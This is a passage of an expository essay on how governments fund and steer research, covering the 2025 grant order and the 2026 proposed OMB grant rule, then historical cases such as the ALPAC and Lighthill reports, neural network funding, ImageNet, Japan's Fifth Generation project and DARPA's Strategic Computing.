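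Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told Congress in July 2026 that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals the NSF funds. After the messages came out, a White House spokesperson said Kratsios had been speaking only for the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The spokesperson also defended DOGE's work as guidance to agencies on "retrospective, one-time grants" in line with the president's order against diversity programs. Terrell's message is good evidence that someone in the White House chose particular grants to end. It doesn't show who chose them, or how many of them the NSF then ended, because the government blacked out the list.

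Judges ruled against many of the administration's terminations. Vergano (2026) reports in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* that observers saw the August order as a reaction to those rulings. Two weeks after the order, the Supreme Court partly sided with the administration. It let NIH keep its terminations in place while the case continued, and indicated that researchers who wanted their money back should go to a different court.

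The order also directed agencies to rewrite their grant terms so that they could end a grant "for convenience," including when the grant no longer advances their priorities. It allowed exceptions for some awards, such as the Commerce Department's subsidies for chip manufacturing, presumably because companies would hesitate to build factories if the government could withdraw its support at any time.

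### The proposed rule

On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, proposed turning the order into binding regulation. The proposed *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would replace rules that the government had described as "guidance, not regulation." Appointees would have to approve competitive grants worth about $200 billion a year, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

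An agency could end a grant at its own discretion. It would have to briefly summarize its reasons but would not have to offer a hearing or an appeal, according to the American Council on Education's *Office of Management and Budget Government-Wide Regulations for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). The researcher could send a brief statement about the costs of stopping, or sue. OMB pointed out that agencies can already end grants that no longer serve their priorities and have long been able to cancel contracts for convenience. But a contractor can charge more to cover the risk of cancellation, whereas a research grant normally covers only costs.

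The rule would also limit international collaboration. An agency would have to find that any international part of a research project was justified and in the national interest. Another provision would bar scientists from using federal money to collaborate with certain countries and organizations, much as Congress has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China since 2011. Agency heads could make exceptions, and scientists could still use other money for these collaborations.

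Some of OMB's changes would help researchers. It encouraged agencies to award grants for several years at a time and to ask for a short statement of interest before a full proposal. If 100 scientists each spent 34 working days on a full proposal, the average that Australian researchers reported, they would spend 3,400 days in total. If each first wrote a two-day statement and the agency invited 30 of them to submit full proposals, the total would fall to 1,220 days.

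### Comments, a pause and a retreat

OMB received 496,769 comments by the July 13 deadline. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit, used AI to sort 51,000 of them and found that 94 percent opposed the rule. Advocacy groups had organized opposition, so the 94 percent figure doesn't measure public opinion. Roll Call reports that Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, also warned that the rule would harm biomedical research and conflict with Congress's control of spending. Arnold & Porter doubted that OMB had the legal authority to issue the whole rule.

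Congress then blocked the rule temporarily. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) explains that Section 157 of a stopgap funding law bars OMB from issuing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on September 2. The law also kept the government open, so the votes overstate opposition to the rule. The pause doesn't cancel the 2025 order, and agencies can still terminate grants under their existing terms.

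The NSF had planned to align its own procedures with the proposal anyway. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that the agency dropped that plan in November for the time being.

As of December 7, Congress had not decided whether to extend the pause. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*, written by an opponent of the rule, reports that Collins and some House Democrats supported an extension, but that negotiators were also trying to fit a defense bill and a farm bill into the same package. If the pause lapses, OMB can publish a final rule once it finishes reviewing the comments. The rule generally couldn't take effect until 30 days after publication, so January 2027 is the earliest likely date.

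### The administration's case

The administration's main argument is that voters can hold a president responsible for grants only if the president can control them. A formal approval process would also identify who made the decision, which is better than a list from a governor's office.

This argument is strongest when people disagree about values rather than science. The order says the NSF wrongly spent millions on AI-powered tools for censoring social media. Researchers who build systems to detect false posts would describe the work differently. Computer scientists can judge whether such a system would work, but they have no special authority on whether taxpayers should fund it.

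The second argument is about waste. OMB cites a 2024 report from the Senate Commerce Committee, which classified 0.29 percent of new NSF grants in 2021 as promoting diversity programs or other left-wing causes, and 27 percent in 2024. The committee's staff relied heavily on keywords, which can flag a chemistry grant because its author promised to recruit a wider range of students. Much of the increase may reflect what applicants thought officials wanted to read, since the research itself probably didn't change ninetyfold in three years. That still supports part of the administration's case, because it suggests the previous administration influenced research too, with less public scrutiny of each decision.

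The administration also thinks that reviewers favor people like themselves. The order tells agencies to award grants to a broad range of recipients "rather than to a select group of repeat ..." and to give less weight to a university's prestige. Jonathan Butcher of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Roll Call that peer review was "deeply in need of reform." The experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which evaluators marked down highly novel proposals, gives this complaint some support.

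But having political appointees approve grants is an odd way to reduce conformity. When two defense agencies turned down the Ingres database in the 1970s, Michael Stonebraker could seek funding from other agencies with different priorities. If appointees at every agency apply the same president's priorities, a scientist whose subject is out of favor has no other government agency to ask.

### The critics' case

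Critics first object that appointees lack the expertise to judge research. An appointee doesn't need much expertise to decide whether a project fits a policy, but does need it to see why an obscure project might matter. Someone reading a list of titles in 1975 could easily have cut the Bakers' work on hidden Markov models.

Favoritism is a greater danger. In a statement quoted by Vergano, Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that the rule would give "politically connected industries a functional veto" over research into the risks of their products. An AI company on good terms with an administration might ask an appointee to stop a university from publishing tests of the company's models. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but an appointee with broad criteria and no duty to explain a rejection could easily hide it.

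Critics also worry about projects that take longer than a presidency. The search for the Higgs boson, a particle detected in 2012, took decades and involved thousands of scientists from dozens of countries. A quarter of the scientists were American. David Miller, a physicist who took part, objected that under the proposed rule such experiments would continue "without American leadership" (Song, 2026, *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*). Russ Paulsen of Research!America, which lobbies for medical research, raised concerns about patients who take risks in a clinical trial that officials then cancel.

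A small yearly risk of cancellation adds up over a long project. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that officials will end a project for reasons unrelated to its progress, a three-year project has an 86 percent chance of finishing, a ten-year project 60 percent, and a twenty-year project 36 percent. Long projects were already at some risk before the rule, as when Congress canceled a partly built particle collider in Texas in 1993. But Congress has to vote to cancel a project, and under the rule one agency could do it by sending a letter.

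Some employees who manage grants told Government Executive they worried that the order would add bureaucracy (*Federal grants must ‘demonstrably advance’ Trump’s agenda, president orders*, 2025). It adds another review to a process in which applicants already wait most of a year, although the White House has since said it wants faster grants.

Appointees could provide much of the desired accountability without approving individual awards, because under the order they also approve the calls for proposals, which set out what an agency will fund. An appointee who opposes research on detecting misinformation could refuse to issue a call for it. That decision would be public, and the appointee would make it before knowing which laboratories would apply, so there would be less room to reward friends or punish critics.

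### What it means for AI research

The administration treats AI as a priority, but that has not protected all AI research. Building systems to detect false or manipulated posts is largely a job for computer scientists, and in April 2025 the NSF announced it would stop funding work against misinformation that could be used to restrict Americans' speech. Terrell's message about the White House list came a month later. The president also asked Congress to cut the NSF's funding for computing research by more than half for fiscal year 2026. Funding is probably safest for AI projects that promise better science or a stronger military, and most at risk for those that study how AI affects speech or treats different groups.

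The proposed rule would bar grantees from using federal money to support theories of disparate-impact liability, under which a policy that looks neutral can be illegal because it hurts one group more than another. ACE reads this as covering studies of disparate impact. A cautious university could therefore advise a computer scientist against applying for a grant to test whether a hiring model rejects more women than men, even though that work might not advance any legal theory.

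Scientists could charge the cost of attending a conference to a grant only if the agency had approved that conference in the terms of the award. This would matter more in AI than in biology, where researchers publish mainly in journals. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, often ones whose dates and locations have not been announced when a three-year grant begins. The limits on foreign collaboration would also matter more in AI than in many fields, because American and Chinese AI researchers have often worked together.

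### Measuring the effect on quality

The evidence on officials who override reviewers' scores is mixed. Li and Agha found that the few NIH grants that officials funded despite poor scores earned more citations than those scores predicted. But Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied NIH fellowships for young scientists and found that reviewers' scores predicted who would go on to an independent research career better than officials' discretion did. In both studies, the officials were NIH staff and institute leaders who knew the science, so neither is a good guide to what political appointees would do.

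Because scores predict so little, occasional vetoes might barely change the average quality of funded research. Suppose NIH funds the best-scoring 13 percent of applications, an appointee vetoes one award in 20 for reasons unrelated to quality, and the next applications in line get the money. If scores are bell-shaped, the average winner scores about half a standard deviation better than an application at the cutoff. The results of Fang and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.19 between scores and citations across all applicants, so each substitution would cost

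0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 0.1

standard deviations of later success. Averaged over all the awards, that is 0.005, far too small to notice. If the appointee instead gave the money to a rejected applicant chosen without regard to score, each substitution would cost about 0.36. Favoritism would therefore do much more damage than the same number of vetoes.

Political vetoes may do more harm by discouraging proposals than by blocking projects. In December 2021 Australia's acting education minister, Stuart Robert, vetoed six of the 593 projects that the Australian Research Council had recommended in its main competition, including studies of student climate protests and of modern China. Though the vetoes were few, they gave any scientist considering similar work a reason to choose another subject. In 2024 Parliament gave an independent board the power to approve most grants and left the minister a narrower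 role that includes national security.

The Soviet Union went much further. In 1948 Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and institutes across the country dismissed geneticists. The field did not recover until the mid-1960s. American appointees have nothing like that power, and scientists can still seek private funding. But the Soviet case illustrates how much more damage a political mistake does when every funder has to follow it.

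An agency could measure the direct effect of appointees' decisions with an experiment. Appointees would review every award that the panel and staff had recommended, and record any veto and the reason for it. The agency would then uphold a random half of the vetoes and give that money to the next proposals in line. It would fund the other vetoed projects anyway. After several years, outside scientists who didn't know which projects had been vetoed would compare the results.

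To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the agency would need about 390 projects in each group. If appointees vetoed 500 awards a year, it would have enough projects in under two years. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,570 in each group, or more than six years of vetoes. The agency would also have to track which subjects scientists stopped proposing, because the experiment can't measure the quality of applications that were never written.

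## Verdicts on whole fields: machine translation, British AI and neural networks

A funder that gives up on a whole field stops many more projects than an appointee who vetoes a single grant. No agency can fund every approach, so funders can't avoid such decisions. They usually ask whether the field's researchers have delivered what they promised and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

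Reviewers criticized machine translation research in the United States in 1966 and much of British AI research in 1973. They were right about much of what they saw, and some of the damage to the two fields came from how funders used their conclusions. People often cite the reviews as blunders because both fields later succeeded.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By 1963 the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the NSF had funded research on machine translation for about a decade, mainly because they wanted to read Russian documents. The NSF's director, acting for all three agencies, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In April 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later attacked speech recognition research. Two of the committee's members had once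 worked on machine translation but had become disillusioned with it, according to Hutchins's paper *ALPAC* (1996).

The committee saw two possible reasons to fund the work. It might be good science, or it might soon give the agencies cheaper or better translations. The agencies had mostly wanted translations, so the committee judged the field on its translations.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) reported no shortage of translators. One federal translation service had 4,000 under contract and used only about 300 in an average month. The whole government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation and had spent about $20 million in ten years on research to automate it.

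Machine translation worked badly. People who read Russian physics papers in raw machine translation were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Human editors could correct the output, but that removed most of the savings. The Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from outside translators, and took an average of 109 days. The federal service charged $16 per 1,000 English words and promised 50 pages in 15 days. Science editors who compared a few samples generally preferred its translations to the Air Force's.

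#### Was the market too small?

The committee thought it made little sense to spend heavily on mechanizing an industry with fewer than 5,000 workers. The potential savings weaken this argument. The committee estimated that the United States spent about $22 million a year on translation. Suppose research cost $2 million a year, the average for the previous decade, and eventually halved that spending, saving $11 million a year from then on. If money a year from now is worth 5 percent less than money today, the research would pay for itself as long as it succeeded within about 38 years. If it had only an even chance of succeeding, it would need to do so within about 27 years.

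Google launched its free translation service in 2006, forty years after the committee's report. So even at the 1966 level of demand, long-term funding was close to a reasonable bet, provided the research would have brought success sooner.

The committee also treated demand as fixed. It knew that scientists had asked one free translation program for five times as much as it could supply, but dismissed this on the grounds that people will always want more of something free. Good machine translation would have made translation almost free. Most of the people who eventually used it would never have hired a translator.

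The stronger argument for cutting back was that nobody knew how to improve the programs much. Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT, told the committee that he expected fully automatic translation to become possible one day, but that researchers still lacked basic knowledge. He had written elsewhere that a computer would have to understand a text to translate it adequately. The existing projects relied mostly on dictionaries and hand-written rules, and more money would probably have produced more work of the same kind.

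#### What the agencies cut

The committee wanted the government to support the computer study of language as a science rather than abandon the subject, and to have people who understood modern linguistics evaluate the proposals. Members of the Academy feared that agencies would use the report as a reason to stop all funding, so Pierce suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on four or five research centers. This was more than the government had been spending on machine translation in an average year.

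The fears were justified. Hutchins found that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and that researchers became almost ashamed to admit an interest in it. But several projects had already ended, including Georgetown University's, which had received no money since 1963, and Harvard's, which stopped in 1964. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972, and the University of Texas's until 1975. Hutchins also thinks the government had spent only $12 million to $13 million on American machine translation research, because much of the Air Force's money seems to have gone into computer equipment.

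Some of the committee's advice was very good. It praised a West German military agency that used a computer to print a glossary for each document. In the agency's tests, translators without such a glossary took 66 percent longer on average. Professional translators still use tools that descend from this idea. Pierce also warned that small experiments had misled the field, and that real progress would require large dictionaries and large collections of text. IBM researchers took this approach in the late 1980s, when they trained a statistical translation program on the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. They needed computing power and digital text that did not exist in 1966.

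The committee underestimated how useful a bad translation could be. It printed four samples of garbled machine output, one of them from a company founded by Peter Toma, who later developed SYSTRAN. The Air Force adopted SYSTRAN in 1970 and the European Commission did in 1976. Staff at both often needed only to find out what a document was about. Hutchins mainly criticizes the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies and ignoring businesses that had to work in several languages. Research continued in Europe and Japan, and the United States fell behind.

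### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council funded most of the country's university science, and in the 1960s it helped start an AI department at Edinburgh with a large grant. By the early 1970s the Council was getting more and more applications for AI research. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) recounts that the Council worried that the field was not producing results, and that Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers.

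The Council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician known for work on fluids and aircraft noise, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in the archives that he worked 39 days and charged £491.40. Agar also found that the Council had given early guidance on what it expected, so the review was less independent than it seemed.

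The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) printed Lighthill's survey of AI together with replies from other scientists. Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as programs that read printed text or work out the structure of a molecule. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and the mind. Category B was supposed to connect the two, and consisted mainly of building robots and writing programs that played games or solved puzzles. Lighthill saw some promise in automation and brain research but thought category B had largely failed, so he doubted that AI was a single field.

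#### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical criticism was that AI researchers had not faced up to what mathematicians call the combinatorial explosion. If a program has b options at each step and looks d steps ahead, it has to consider

b × b × … × b = bᵈ

sequences. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead means considering 810,000 sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means about 656 billion. A computer that is 1,000 times faster can look only about two moves further.

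Programs could avoid most of this work if they contained information about which options were worth considering, but in 1972 a programmer usually had to supply that information by hand for each new problem. Lighthill concluded that specialized programs could succeed and that general ones would not, at least for a long time.

Lighthill declined to predict beyond the end of the century, and his forecast up to then was fairly accurate. Before 2000, nobody built a general system that could learn across a wide range of subjects. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with very fast search and extensive hand-coded chess knowledge, a combination Lighthill had described in weaker chess programs.

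Lighthill was wrong about some narrower tasks. The report called handwriting recognition completely out of reach, but in the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten checks. It called large spending on recognizing ordinary speech "wholly wasted," yet James and Janet Baker's company released its dictation program in 1997. Both systems learned from examples, an approach Lighthill had expected to work only on very small problems.

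#### Disagreement among the experts

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that category B had its own scientific aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behavior. He took the B to stand for basic research and argued that work in the other two categories would struggle without it. John McCarthy thought most AI researchers would not recognize their work in the three categories. Agar finds it ironic that Donald Michie, the director at Edinburgh and Lighthill's fiercest British critic, had divided the field in a very similar way in an earlier report to the Council.

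Not all the experts defended their field. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had helped to found the Edinburgh department, largely agreed with Lighthill and valued AI mainly as a way to understand human thought. A panel of AI researchers might therefore have split, though it would probably have judged research on robots less harshly than Lighthill did.

Lighthill, the Council's outside reviewer, had the advantage of having no stake in the field, so he could admit it if the field was failing. But two months gave him little time to learn to distinguish research that was progressing slowly from research that was going nowhere. He knew this and called the report a "highly personal view," meant to be read alongside specialist advice. The report made no costed recommendations.

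#### The effect on British AI

Support for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024). The department grew again after 1983 with money from Alvey, a national computing program. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, helped write a 1982 review that recommended a major upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

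Lighthill's report was only one cause of Edinburgh's troubles. The founders had been quarreling over administration and access to computers, and one of them had left in 1970. Lighthill later claimed that the report had helped AI at Edinburgh by prompting a reorganization. That is a generous reading, because the department nearly disappeared that decade. Its researchers still finished a robot that could assemble toys from a heap of parts, and wrote a version of Prolog that helped spread the programming language around the world.

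Lighthill also judged two ideas that later became important to AI differently. He thought that studies of neural networks, which are loosely modeled on brain cells, might help explain memory and classification. Longuet-Higgins's group had published an early network of this kind in 1969, and Longuet-Higgins supervised the doctorate of Geoffrey Hinton, who became one of the founders of modern AI. But Lighthill dismissed category B, which included game playing. In the early 1960s, Michie had built a machine out of matchboxes that learned to play tic-tac-toe from wins and losses. Williams and colleagues consider it a very early example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Lighthill did not expect either idea to produce the general systems of the 2020s.

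### Who paid for neural networks and reinforcement learning

Neural networks received military money from the start. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron with support from the Office of Naval Research. The network learned to sort simple images by adjusting the strength of its connections whenever it made a mistake. In 1958 the Navy told reporters that it expected to build the first machine in about a year for $100,000, and that later ones would walk, talk and be conscious.

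Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose laboratory at MIT depended on ARPA's grants, showed in *Perceptrons* (1969) how little the simplest version could do. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold, θ. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should answer yes only when exactly one of them is 1. It then needs

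w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ

The perceptron must also output no when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1.

A second layer of artificial neurons solves this problem, but nobody at the time had a good way to train several layers. Many researchers took the book as a verdict on the whole approach, although no funder had commissioned the book. American support for neural networks was already weakening, and it then became scarce and stayed so for more than a decade.

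The approach survived because other funders had their own reasons for supporting it. In the late 1970s the Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts to test a theory by Harry Klopf, one of its scientists, that individual brain cells seek rewards. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who worked on the project, turned the idea into the modern theory of reinforcement learning. They received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models.

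In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It works backward from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. The Office of Naval Research again supported their work, as did the System Development Foundation, a private charity. At Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun then used AT&T's money to develop networks that read checks.

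Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly to avoid depending on American military funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gets money from governments and private donors, helped pay for the position. In 2004 CIFAR began a program under Hinton that brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others who still believed in neural networks when most of their colleagues did not. The program cost only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, which went largely to meetings and exchanges among people who already had university jobs. Canada's ordinary research grants and the universities therefore covered much of the real cost.

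#### ImageNet

Learning programs also needed examples. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that grew to more than 14 million. Li has said that every federal grant application for the project failed. One reviewer wrote that it was shameful for Princeton to work on such a topic. Companies such as Google and Microsoft provided part of the funding through research grants. Students would have taken decades to label the pictures, so the team hired tens of thousands of people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

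The reviewers had some reason for doubt. Most researchers thought computers needed better algorithms, and collecting photographs looked more like clerical work than science. But if Li had given up, the panels' caution about an unusual proposal could have delayed the field by years.

| Work | Main public payers | Main private payers |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, from 1957 | Office of Naval Research, Air Force | |
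| Reinforcement learning, from the late 1970s | Air Force, later the NSF | |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | Office of Naval Research | System Development Foundation |
| Networks for reading checks, from 1988 | | AT&T |
| CIFAR's program, from 2004 | Canadian governments | Donors |
| ImageNet, from 2007 | | Google, Microsoft |
| Transformer, 2017 | | Google |

Universities, some of them public, also paid salaries and other costs that the table leaves out.

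### Industry takes over

ImageNet's organizers ran an annual contest in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network called AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They had trained it in less than a week on two Nvidia graphics cards, which were developed for video games and cost about $500 each.

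Companies reacted faster than any funding agency could have. Within months the three researchers had sold their tiny company to Google at auction for $44 million, probably far more than CIFAR had spent on the whole program. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013, and Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. The companies could offer large salaries and had the computers and data that bigger networks needed.

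In 2017 a Google team published the transformer, which it had built for machine translation, the problem that ALPAC had judged hopeless in the near term. Public money had supported much of the earlier neural network research the team relied on. Google paid for the transformer itself but published the design, so competitors could use it too.

Until about 2014, universities released most notable machine learning models. In 2024 companies produced nearly 90 percent of them, up from about 60 percent the year before, according to Stanford's AI Index. Cost explains much of the shift. OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, enough to run CIFAR's program at its original size for over a century.

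### The ideas that failed

The history of neural networks gives good support to the usual lesson that small, long-term grants can sustain work on an unfashionable idea until it becomes practical. Hinton's group needed decades of work on the method before computers were powerful enough and datasets large enough, and companies had little reason to wait that long. But some companies did invest early, as AT&T did in LeCun's work, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all had university posts by 2004. Without CIFAR they would probably have continued, with less contact with one another and perhaps fewer students. Its program may have brought the breakthrough forward by some years, but nobody can say how many.

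We also know about this program because it succeeded. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project was just as long-term and unfashionable. It began in 1984 with money from a group of American computer companies and later received government support. For about four decades its staff entered common sense by hand as logical rules, but the project never led to general intelligence. A funder in 1990 would have had trouble telling which of the two ideas deserved another 20 years of funding.

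The case for backing many such ideas depends on how often one works. If each costs $5 million over ten years and a success is worth $1 billion to society, the benefits exceed the cost as long as more than one in 200 succeeds because of the agency's money. The real rate could be one in 50 or one in 5,000, and as with DARPA's projects, nobody has a complete list of the failures.

The number of funders mattered too, as it had for the Ingres database. Neural networks had support from the Navy, the Air Force, a telephone company and a Canadian institute, which did not all lose interest at once. By contrast, machine translation in the United States depended on three agencies that had asked for a joint review, and British AI depended mainly on one council.

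## National programs with fixed goals: Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing and the Genesis Mission

A government can get a technology wrong by abandoning a field, or by committing to a single approach before anyone knows whether it will work. In the 1980s Japan and the United States each ran a ten-year program to build intelligent machines. In November 2025 the United States began the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI.

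In a national program with a fixed goal, officials announce a technical goal and a deadline, choose an approach, and divide the work among companies and laboratories. They then judge the program by whether it meets the goal. A definite goal makes it easier to get money from a legislature and lets many teams build parts that are meant to fit together. But officials have to describe the finished product at the start, when they know the least about how to build it.

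### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had helped Japanese companies catch up with American ones in memory chips, and by the late 1970s it wanted to lead. A committee met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 to choose the technology, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), which condenses an English-language history of the project from a Japanese computing journal. Engineers had distinguished earlier generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense chips, but the fifth was supposed to differ in how it worked, by reasoning from a store of knowledge.

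National pride was also a motive. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who visited in 1982, wrote then that the project would answer the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas. He quoted that description in *Report* (Shapiro, 1992) when he returned to evaluate the results.

In 1982 MITI and the computer manufacturers set up a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). The companies lent it researchers and the ministry paid for the research. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Foreigners imagined something much larger, and the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the moon landing. The actual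 budget averaged about $38 million a year over eleven years, while IBM alone spent several billion dollars a year on research and development.

#### The bet on logic

ICOT committed to logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out the answer. For example, a programmer might enter the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user then asks for Yumi's grandparents, the computer searches for anyone who fits the rule and finds Aiko. Each application of a rule counts as one logical inference. The committee aimed for a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second.

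Logic also seemed to suit parallel computers, which run many processors at once. If several rules might answer a question, different processors can try them at the same time. The committee expected logic to serve both of its aims, building machines that reason and building machines that work in parallel.

The two aims turned out to conflict. Prolog, the main logic programming language, tries one possibility after another, backing up when it gets stuck, and it had no good way to coordinate many processors. Kazunori Ueda, a researcher at ICOT, designed a language in which the program commits to one rule whose conditions hold and drops the alternatives. ICOT built the rest of the project on this idea. The new language made parallel programs practical, but it lacked Prolog's automatic search through every alternative, which had been much of Prolog's appeal for AI.

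#### What ICOT built

By 1989 the Fifth Generation project had a machine with 64 processors. It was too heavy to bring to a demonstration near Chicago, so the researchers showed one with 16 processors, which was the size of two refrigerators and could not talk. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran the project, told the Los Angeles Times that the main goal was now parallel processing rather than understanding language.

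ICOT came much closer to its hardware targets by 1992. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reports about 1,000 processors in total, spread over several machines from different manufacturers. Edward Feigenbaum, who had co-written a popular 1983 book warning that Japan might take over computing, evaluated the results for American readers with Shrobe in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). They reported a speed of 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range, and praised the programming system. But ICOT had built applications, such as programs for legal reasoning and genetics, only as demonstrations. The manufacturers lost interest because they saw few programs their customers wanted, and because the whole system depended on a language outside the mainstream.

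The manufacturers built one-off prototypes and put none of them into production, according to Tech Monitor.

#### Why ordinary computers won

The project's own figures help to explain why. On ICOT's machines, the speed of a single processor quadrupled about every three years. Suppose ordinary computers improve at that rate, and a special-purpose machine starts out ten times faster than they are. Its lead lasts

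3 × log 10 / log 4 ≈ 5 years

unless engineers keep redesigning it. A company that sells millions of ordinary chips can spread the cost of each redesign over all of them, but ICOT's machines had almost no buyers.

The software might have stayed in use longer than the hardware if people could have run it on other machines. ICOT gave much of it away, but the large programs needed ICOT's own machines, and the version for Unix, a widely used operating system, was good enough only for learning the language. In 1993, more than a decade after the Fifth Generation project began, the ministry started a two-year follow-on project to move the software to ordinary computers. Shapiro reported that every evaluator at a 1992 workshop seemed to agree that tying the software to special machines had reduced its influence. Some thought that spending so much on hardware had been a mistake.

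#### The case for the project

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argued that commercial results were never the goal and that MITI meant to fund basic research that would benefit everyone. The planning committee's discussions partly support this view, since members spoke of moving from catching up with foreign industry to contributing to world science. But Shapiro, who admired the project, had hoped that by 1992 logic programming would have proved its superiority and commercial applications would be well on their way, and the project fell short of that.

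The better argument for the Fifth Generation project is that its researchers gained skills and contacts. Japanese researchers seldom changed employers, and *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri, 1997) found that lending them to a temporary institute was an effective way around this. They took what they learned back to their companies. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) described their new contacts abroad as extremely important for Japan. A June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* (Watkins), credited the project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. That is a real benefit, though MITI could probably have trained them just as well on computers that people went on to use.

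Most of the favorable judgments come from people with a stake in the subject. The evaluators wanted ICOT to stay open. Shapiro, whose programming language had influenced Ueda's, joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had come to the workshop to wage psychological warfare on the two MITI officials present.

### Alvey and ESPRIT

European governments reacted to the announcement of the Japanese project well before it had results. Britain started the Alvey program, which helped revive AI at Edinburgh, and the European Commission started ESPRIT, a larger program for information technology. Both programs paid companies and universities to work together on research that was still some way from a product.

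Treleaven recalled in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that European companies and universities had barely spoken to each other before this, even within one country. By 1992 his university, University College London, worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. This change in how Europe organized research lasted, although neither program made European companies leaders in computing.

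### Strategic Computing

The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA planned to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together, so that each would be ready when the others needed it.

DARPA commissioned a history of the Strategic Computing program, then withdrew its support before the historians had finished. Roland and Shiman (2002) explained in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA did so because a favorable book would have looked like a whitewash and its enemies would have used an unfavorable one. Even the program's veterans disagreed about its goals and what it had achieved.

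Part of the disagreement came from how DARPA had sold the program. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office and had helped design the internet's basic protocols, wanted to advance the technology broadly and let uses emerge, much as ARPA had done in the 1960s. According to the Good Science Project's study of the program, Kahn thought it foolish to promise particular products from such uncertain research. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would not pay for a "technology base," so he promised three military systems with target dates. Cooper got the money, but DARPA then had to start building the systems at about the same time as the technology they depended on.

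#### Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was supposed to be an electronic crew member that watched the aircraft's systems, suggested tactics and took spoken commands. It consisted of five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human experts. DARPA gave $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies were willing to pay half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter.

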